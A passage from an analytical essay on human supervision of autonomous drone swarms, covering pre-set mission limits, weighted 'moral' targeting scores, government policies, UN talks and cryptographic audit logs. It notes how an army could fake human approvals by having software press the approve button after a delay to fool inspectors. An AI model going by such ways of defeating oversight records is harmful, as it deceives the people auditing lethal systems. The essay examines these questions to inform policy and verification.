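A supervisor who catches 70 percent of the errors in the town still lets three wrong attacks through. With no supervisor, the same software makes one wrong attack in every five missions over the wood. The drawback of the area limit is that the swarm cannot attack the tanks in the town.

A limit on the number of attacks is especially useful against common-mode failure. If a hundred armed drones share a flaw, a limit of four attacks across the swarm allows at most four wrong attacks, even if the supervisor does not intervene.

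It also matters who sets the limits. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, SIPRI, 2019) contrasts two air defence systems. Commanders of Aegis warships write new limits for each mission, while Patriot operators choose from several pre-programmed modes. Verbruggen relays the argument that Aegis therefore reflects the intent of the mission commander, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers. A swarm with only three factory settings could have the same weakness as Patriot, reflecting its designers' intent rather than its commander's.

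Verbruggen also warns that swarms with no central controller, though better at coping with jamming, are harder to predict, and that cheap drones have weaker sensors. An area limit suits such swarms fairly well, because a commander doesn't need to predict where each drone will go inside the boundary. A target-type limit suits them much less, because it depends on how well the drones' sensors can identify targets.

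### Omand's moral settings

David Omand, who headed the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ in 1996–97, wants commanders to set moral rules as well as boundaries. In 2014, he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from a talk in June 2026, he writes that advances such as generative AI have changed his mind. He expects the speed of war to move people from approving each attack ("in the loop") to supervising weapons that follow rules set in advance ("on the loop").

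Omand told The Guardian, in an interview relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, that a drone's decision can be divided into six variables. Before the mission, a person would set the weight of each variable, along with figures such as the expected share of civilians near the target. Omand calls this an "adaptive moral control layer". He mentions considerations such as whether the target is legitimate, how certain the identification is and how many civilians might die.

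In a very simple version, with invented numbers, destroying a missile launcher adds 10 points, each expected civilian death subtracts 5, and the drone attacks if the total is above zero. If the software calculates a 90 percent chance that it has found a launcher and estimates one civilian death, the total is 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, so the drone attacks. If the commander had set the deduction for each death at 10, the total would be −1 and the drone would not attack.

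An advantage of writing down the penalty for a civilian death is that an investigator can ask the commander why it was 5 points and not 10, but would struggle to reconstruct what a soldier thought during three seconds under fire. Omand argues that the commander who set the weights should answer for the result.

But no weight can correct for something the software hasn't detected. If the drone counts no civilians because they are inside a bus, the total is 9 whether the penalty for a death is 5 points or 5,000. Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, objects that AI only processes data and can't distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether a loss of life is proportionate. Software may well do better than Cole suggests in easy cases, but the bus example illustrates his objection.

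Boulanin and colleagues also point out that the law forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, yet the two have no common unit. Omand's points supply a common unit, so a person still makes the value judgement, but for cases they haven't seen.

Omand's hopes for accountability also depend on what happens after launch. An attack drone that explodes will usually destroy its log, and one that is jammed can't transmit a copy. The commander's settings would survive, but not the pictures that led to the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose swarm kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted.

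### A bus, a surrender and a field of decoys

After the drones have launched, the attack could go wrong if a civilian bus drives into the wood, soldiers try to surrender, or the tanks turn out to be fakes.

| Limit | Bus enters the area | Soldiers surrender | Decoys look like tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Helps if it leaves out roads | Little help | Keeps the explosions away from civilians |
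| Time | Helps, because fewer buses arrive | Little help | Little help |
| Target type | Helps unless the software misreads the bus | Helps soldiers on foot | Helps only if the decoys are crude |
| Number of attacks | Caps the harm | Caps the harm | Saves warheads, but protects real tanks |
| Conditions for return | Help if the software notices the bus | Help if the software recognises the surrender | Little help |

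The swarm could harm the bus in two ways. Its software could mistake the bus for an armoured vehicle, or it could correctly attack a tank just as the bus drives past. The target-type limit addresses only the first. Requiring a drone to break off if another vehicle is within 50 metres of the target could prevent the second, if the software keeps checking until the last moment. An enemy who learned of this rule could park tanks next to buses to protect them. Closing the road, or posting an observer who can call off the launch, would address both dangers.

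Surrender is harder to cover with limits set before launch. The law protects soldiers who surrender, but they do so in different ways. One may wave a white T-shirt, while another drops his rifle and lies down. A swarm that may attack only vehicles won't select either of them, which is a strong argument for that limit. But the limit doesn't protect a tank crew standing beside their tank with their hands up or waving a cloth from the hatch.

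Engineers could program the drones to hold fire when they detect a white flag. Boulanin and colleagues reply that this would still remove a person's ability to adapt to the situation, or to show mercy where the law doesn't require it. Enemy crews could also paint white flags on every tank. For attacks on crewed vehicles, a person with live video and an abort button is much better than any of the five limits.

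Decoys defeat the target-type limit because they are built to look like real targets. Suppose the wood holds four real tanks and 12 decoys that the software can't tell from real ones. With a limit of four attacks, the swarm hits one real tank on average. Without the limit on attacks, it could destroy all four, but it would need 16 armed drones. The commander could require a warm engine as well as the right shape. The enemy would then have to build better decoys, but the swarm would ignore a real tank that had been parked all night.

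A decoy beside a hospital would be more dangerous than one in the wood. Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and other places where civilians are likely to be, so that the weapon won't attack there. This would keep the weapon from attacking the decoy if the hospital was on the map. But the map could be out of date. A targeting database reportedly still listed the school in Minab as a military site.

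### When the forecast goes wrong

Limits set before launch depend on a forecast that the area will stay much as it was when someone last looked. If civilian vehicles enter the wood at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2).

| Time since the last look | Chance that a civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% |
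| 20 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 8 hours | 98% |

The swarm over the wood hunts for only 20 minutes, but its last permitted attack comes an hour after the 9:30 photograph, so the relevant figure is 39 percent. A commander who looks only at the 20-minute limit will underestimate the risk. A vehicle that enters would be harmed only if the software misread it or attacked something close by.

The forecast can also be wrong from the start. The limits in Zaporizhzhia directed the drones to the right petrol station but did not account for the nearby apartment building. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a victim.

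Armies may also widen the limits when a battle goes badly. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told RTVI that people will "definitely" switch off a drone's built-in moral code when it suits them. He also expects AI to follow the laws of war better than people have, and thinks the bigger problem is the people who break them. Even without switching anything off, a commander who had just watched two tanks escape could think it reasonable to enlarge the area or extend the mission. If the commander doubles the area over the wood, and traffic doubles with it, the chance that a civilian vehicle has entered rises from 39 to 63 percent. Extending the mission by two hours as well raises it to 95 percent.

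If the limits are wide enough, very little human judgement remains. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian developer who described the ten-drone test attack, said of the area selected for such a swarm that "we know everything will be dead". A human decision comes before every death there because a person chose the area, but the same is true of a minefield. Boulanin and colleagues call landmines perhaps the oldest autonomous weapons, and describe how armies tried to control them with fences and warning signs. Those measures failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

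### Short missions, empty areas and material targets

Supporters of pre-set limits can answer much of this by making the limits tight. If a search drone sends back a new picture five minutes before the last attack, the chance of an unnoticed vehicle falls from 39 to 4 percent. An army can resist pressure to widen the limits by letting only a higher headquarters change the settings. It can also build limits into the hardware, for example by using a battery that lasts only 25 minutes, so that no change of settings lets the drone loiter overnight.

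Choosing an empty area helps with nearly every problem except surrender. Omand contrasts a tethered sea mine in a declared minefield with an autonomous system in a crowded city, and he is right that the mine raises far easier questions. But someone has to confirm that the area is empty and keep it empty. This is easier around a warship, which can warn other ships and aircraft by radio, than in a wood where people may be hiding from the fighting.

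Restricting the swarm to material targets works best when those targets are always military. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a commander may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the target type is a lawful target, and give naval vessels and incoming missiles as examples. But a bridge or a house can stop being a lawful target when soldiers leave. Incoming missiles and drones are the easiest case because they have no crew who could surrender.

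Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless doubt that limits on the weapon alone will often be enough, and think live human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Some of the experts they consulted expected better technology to reduce the need for user control during an attack, while others thought the law would always require people to judge the particular context. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020) compares definitions from states and organisations and finds that they disagree about whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack.

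Better software could well reduce the bus problem and part of the decoy problem, but a commander still couldn't know at 10:00 who will want to surrender at 10:20. On missions where that could happen, pre-set limits are useful alongside a live supervisor, but they are a poor replacement for one.

In November 2026, the Red Cross urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). An army that followed this advice could still send an unsupervised swarm against incoming drones, but not against soldiers attacking on foot, even though one Ukrainian operator said that launching several drones together works especially well against massed assaults.

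## What governments have promised and what they are changing

If armies are going to remove human supervisors because their opponents automate, we would expect governments to be changing their rules and plans already to allow it. Some are, but the evidence is easy to misread because a government's rules may permit far more than its officials admit, and its forces may do something different from both.

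Official promises are also worded so loosely that keeping them does not guarantee close human supervision. The United States promises "appropriate" human judgment, and Britain promises "context-appropriate" human involvement. Either country's forces could go from approving each attack to monitoring attacks on a screen, and then to only setting limits before launch, without breaking the promise.

### What the American rule requires

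The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but it sets conditions. A weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off.

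Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

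Under one exemption especially relevant to swarms, an operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it attacks only objects, not people, to defend drones that are already deployed. A swarm with a person on the loop could therefore shoot down enemy drones in its own defence without that review. This is close to the swarm-against-swarm fight in which speed matters most. But the review would apply if the Pentagon removed the operator.

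American officials describe a stricter practice than the directive requires. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official didn't say which decisions count as critical. The statement is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, unless the Pentagon doesn't count Phalanx as AI.

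The statement is also not a promise about the future. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, but have said that it may be compelled to do so if its competitors do. The officials are saying that American restraint depends on what other countries do, which is very close to the last step of the race argument.

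### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, without an announcement, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document and found a new chapter on the future, according to its report, which NDTV carried. The chapter describes current systems, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, and a predicted move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

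This is the clearest official support for the race argument, because it gives both of the argument's main reasons, speed and the adversary. It also describes the same path, with humans moving from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop.

However, the doctrine says only that full autonomy "may" be necessary, and doesn't order anyone to remove a supervisor. Military planners are supposed to consider unpleasant possibilities. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other work.

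The warnings are less specific than the forecast. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them, so other policies, including the directive, had to. Two months later, the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

### The directive that hasn't appeared

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had not issued a new version by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. The 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force.

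The memorandum gives little detail about what the new version should require. It calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Giving a supervisor an abort button would meet that definition. Having a commander review the results afterwards and change the settings for the next mission might meet it too. The phrase "human judgment", which is central to the present directive, doesn't appear in the memorandum. The Pentagon may still keep the phrase, but the White House hasn't told it to.

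The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help the Pentagon correct a bad rule quickly, but they could also let it relax supervision a little each year, with no single change large enough to cause much opposition. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

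Congress may set a stricter minimum. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. Under the draft, weapons would have to allow for human supervision and include ways to intervene or end an attack, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee based much of this text on another bill, which would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). That requirement would be hard to meet with a deployed swarm that cuts its own radio link, although this would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "monitor".

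A law would protect supervision better than a directive, because the Pentagon couldn't change a law by itself. But the Senate draft also urges the Pentagon to use autonomy as much as it can, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon.

### Money, staff and a new command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission, quoted in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), is to help build and sustain large numbers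 of affordable uncrewed systems and win "the cost exchange", and it doesn't mention supervision.

The command is still a plan. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the president could create it under existing law, but Vincent reports that it needs authorization from Congress. Support in Congress looked tenuous in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

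Even if the command succeeds, its success will be evidence that the United States wants more drones, but not that it wants fewer supervisors. Supervision could still weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. If the number of drones grows tenfold and the number of trained supervisors only doubles, each supervisor will have five times as many drones to watch.

The Pentagon has had trouble staffing even its existing safeguards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously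 monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, and they included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as weapons. Still, it suggests that supervision can erode through neglect. In a January speech, Hegseth called military AI a race and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

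The Pentagon has also objected to limits set by its suppliers. In January, Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and an appeals court upheld the decision, according to C4ISRNET. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about permission for future uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons, though he said the weapons might prove critical to national defence. His objection would therefore weaken if the models became reliable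 enough.

### Britain's flexible promise

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or only set its operating limits, so a swarm that nobody can recall after launch could comply with the policy.

British ministers still use this language. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, the defence minister Luke Pollard told parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. He also said that autonomous weapons can help forces operate in "contested and access-denied environments". Radio links are most likely to fail in those environments, so the human involvement he promises may often have to end at launch.

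British forces have run only modest tests, such as the army's experiments with eight drones. But Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data.

Better data could reduce the machines' errors, which would support the compensation claim but weaken the case for keeping supervisors. British policy sets no error rate at which live supervision may end, so it gives no way to tell which effect will be stronger.

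### Russia, Ukraine and China

These three governments also endorse human control in some form, but the evidence about what their forces do varies greatly.

| | Stated policy | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | People should keep control, but each state should decide how | Operators choose targets for most Molniya drones; later V2Us had no modem |
| Ukraine | It doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person | Operators choose most targets; a developer described one attack without a link |
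| China | The world should ban a narrow class of weapons that nobody can stop | State television shows swarms, but there is little evidence of how people supervise them |

Russia's practice differs most clearly from the ordinary meaning of human control. People chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target, but they could not stop the drones once the drones were near it. Russia could argue that planning the mission was a form of control, and its stated policy is loose enough to allow that answer. Russia still keeps human approval for some weapons, however, and its state arms company advertises a ten-drone group that waits for an operator to confirm the target.

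Ukraine is the best available test of how long human supervision lasts in war. It is fighting for its survival under heavy jamming, and Russia has used the V2U, an autonomous drone, against it since early 2025. Ukrainian operators still seem to choose most targets, which suggests that pressure from an automated opponent does not quickly force human supervisors out.

Ukraine's record doesn't prove the claim, because the software may not be good enough yet, and pilots who distrust it now may accept a better version next year. Ukraine also depends on foreign governments that might object to fully autonomous attacks. But the record is evidence against the idea that armies will drop supervision as soon as an opponent automates.

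China's stated policy is less strict than it sounds. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks described the weapons it was concerned about as having five traits: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A swarm that an operator could abort would fall outside this description, even if nobody ever monitored it.

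Chinese swarms have no public combat record, so there is little practice to compare with that policy. The White House memorandum still accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Russia's conduct gives the accusation some support. Public evidence shows what China's drones can do in demonstrations but not how its army would supervise them. American planners who remove supervisors to match China could therefore be responding to a practice that doesn't exist.

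### The Shenzhen understanding

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. However, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that China's account included a broader line about keeping AI "always under human control".

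Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" could describe almost any arrangement in which a person starts the mission. The two governments would have to agree whether that person must see the target, and how soon before the attack. Without those details, neither could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

The American and Chinese governments reached an earlier, narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024, when both stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is easier to keep than a promise to approve every drone attack, which an army would have to keep even during the busiest hours of a war, because leaders don't expect to make thousands of nuclear decisions a day.

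### Two more years in Geneva

Most of the international negotiation takes place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, the last day of a session of government experts, American and Russian diplomats got several requirements removed from the group's draft on lethal autonomous weapons, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI. One would have had a person check targets selected by AI before an attack. Others would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably. The changes took about 15 hours in a closed meeting, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. The newspaper cites three people familiar with the talks. The American and Russian foreign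 ministries and the UN didn't respond to the newspaper.

If the account is right, it is more informative than most public statements, because the two governments rejected a specific duty to check targets. This suggests that both want to be free to stop checking. It doesn't prove that their forces have stopped, since a government may refuse a legal duty and still follow the practice, and the United States has long preferred flexible wording.

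The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The members agreed to spend two years working on an "instrument". The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

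Under the mandate, the experts will consider how existing law applies to these weapons, what measures countries need to carry out that law, and whether it needs new rules. They will then recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something voluntary. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't ordered negotiations, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

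Both reactions are reasonable. The members had talked for more than ten years without agreeing to write anything of this kind, so the mandate is progress. But the governments that opposed a check on each target can still block one in 2028, and armies can replace several generations of drone software before then.

### How an outsider could check

Even a strict treaty would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can count drones in satellite photographs or examine wreckage, but neither shows whether a person approved an attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in an attack. The evidence investigators can find usually has more than one explanation.

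| Sign | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The wreckage has no antenna | Nobody could stop the drone by radio | The drone trailed a fibre-optic cable to its pilot |
| The attack continued under heavy jamming | Software chose the target | A person approved the target before the link failed |
| Ten drones attacked within a second | Nobody approved each attack | A person had approved all ten targets earlier |
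| The wreckage has a working modem | A person could intervene | Nobody was watching |

Governments could try to solve this with logs. When an operator approves an attack, the control station can record the picture on the screen, the time and the decision. Because the record is stored there, it survives when the drone explodes. But an army could alter its records later, and it won't want to show an enemy everything its cameras saw.

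A scheme that uses cryptography could deal with much of this. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed something along these lines in 2013. It might work as follows:

1. The control station saves the record of an attack.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one pixel of the record.
3. The army immediately sends the hash to an outside body. The hash doesn't reveal the picture.
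4. Months later, inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the army must show them the matching records.

Inspectors wouldn't need to see many records to detect widespread cheating. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks in a month, 100 of them without human approval. If inspectors check 30 records at random, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved attack. If only ten attacks lacked approval, the chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 260 records to raise it to 95 percent.

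Even an imperfect check could reassure a rival. If an army saw a 30 percent chance that its opponent was launching a tenth of its attacks without human approval, a sample of 30 attacks that had all been approved would lower that estimate to less than 2 percent. This is far below the 25 percent at which an army in the two-player model removes its own supervisors.

These figures are valid only if the army records events honestly in the first place. An army could leave unapproved attacks out of the log. Inspectors could compare the number of hashes with the number of strikes that victims and journalists have documented, but in a large war they would struggle to tell which craters came from which weapons. An army could also use software to press the approve button. Approvals that all arrive half a second after the request would look suspicious, so an army doing this would program the software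 to wait ten seconds.

A log also can't show that a supervisor checked the target properly. At Minab, complete approval records might have shown that people approved the strike, but the targeting data would still have been wrong. Logs are therefore better evidence that supervision is still in use than that it is effective, and the durability claim requires both.

Inspectors could examine the drones themselves. Reading the software wouldn't help for long, because an army can install a new version after the inspectors leave. A more durable safeguard would be a separate chip that arms the warhead only after it receives a coded approval. Inspectors could open a random sample of drones and check that the chip is there and that the warhead can't work without it. But an army would have to let foreigners take apart its weapons, and a country at war won't let its enemy do that. Such inspections seem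 more plausible between rivals at peace, such as the United States and China.

The other approach is to limit features that outsiders can see. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working receiver, cap the number of drones on a launch vehicle, or restrict how long an armed drone can stay in the air. Investigators could check the first rule by examining wreckage, and satellites could help check the second. A V2U without a modem would break the receiver rule, whatever its operators said about their procedures.

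Such limits control what a weapon can do, but not how people use it. A drone with a receiver may have nobody sending it commands, and a cap on launch vehicles would restrict well-supervised swarms as much as unsupervised ones. Small drones are also easy to hide and modify. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can buy or build autonomous weapons, and treaty inspections would not cover these groups.

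Domestic audits face fewer of these obstacles, because a legislature can demand records that its government would never show a rival. American law already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress annually through 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate's draft bill would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central record of failures and near misses. Auditors could use these records to check whether operators were spending less time on each decision, or whether more weapons were attacking without an operator's decision.

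The public might still learn very little. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
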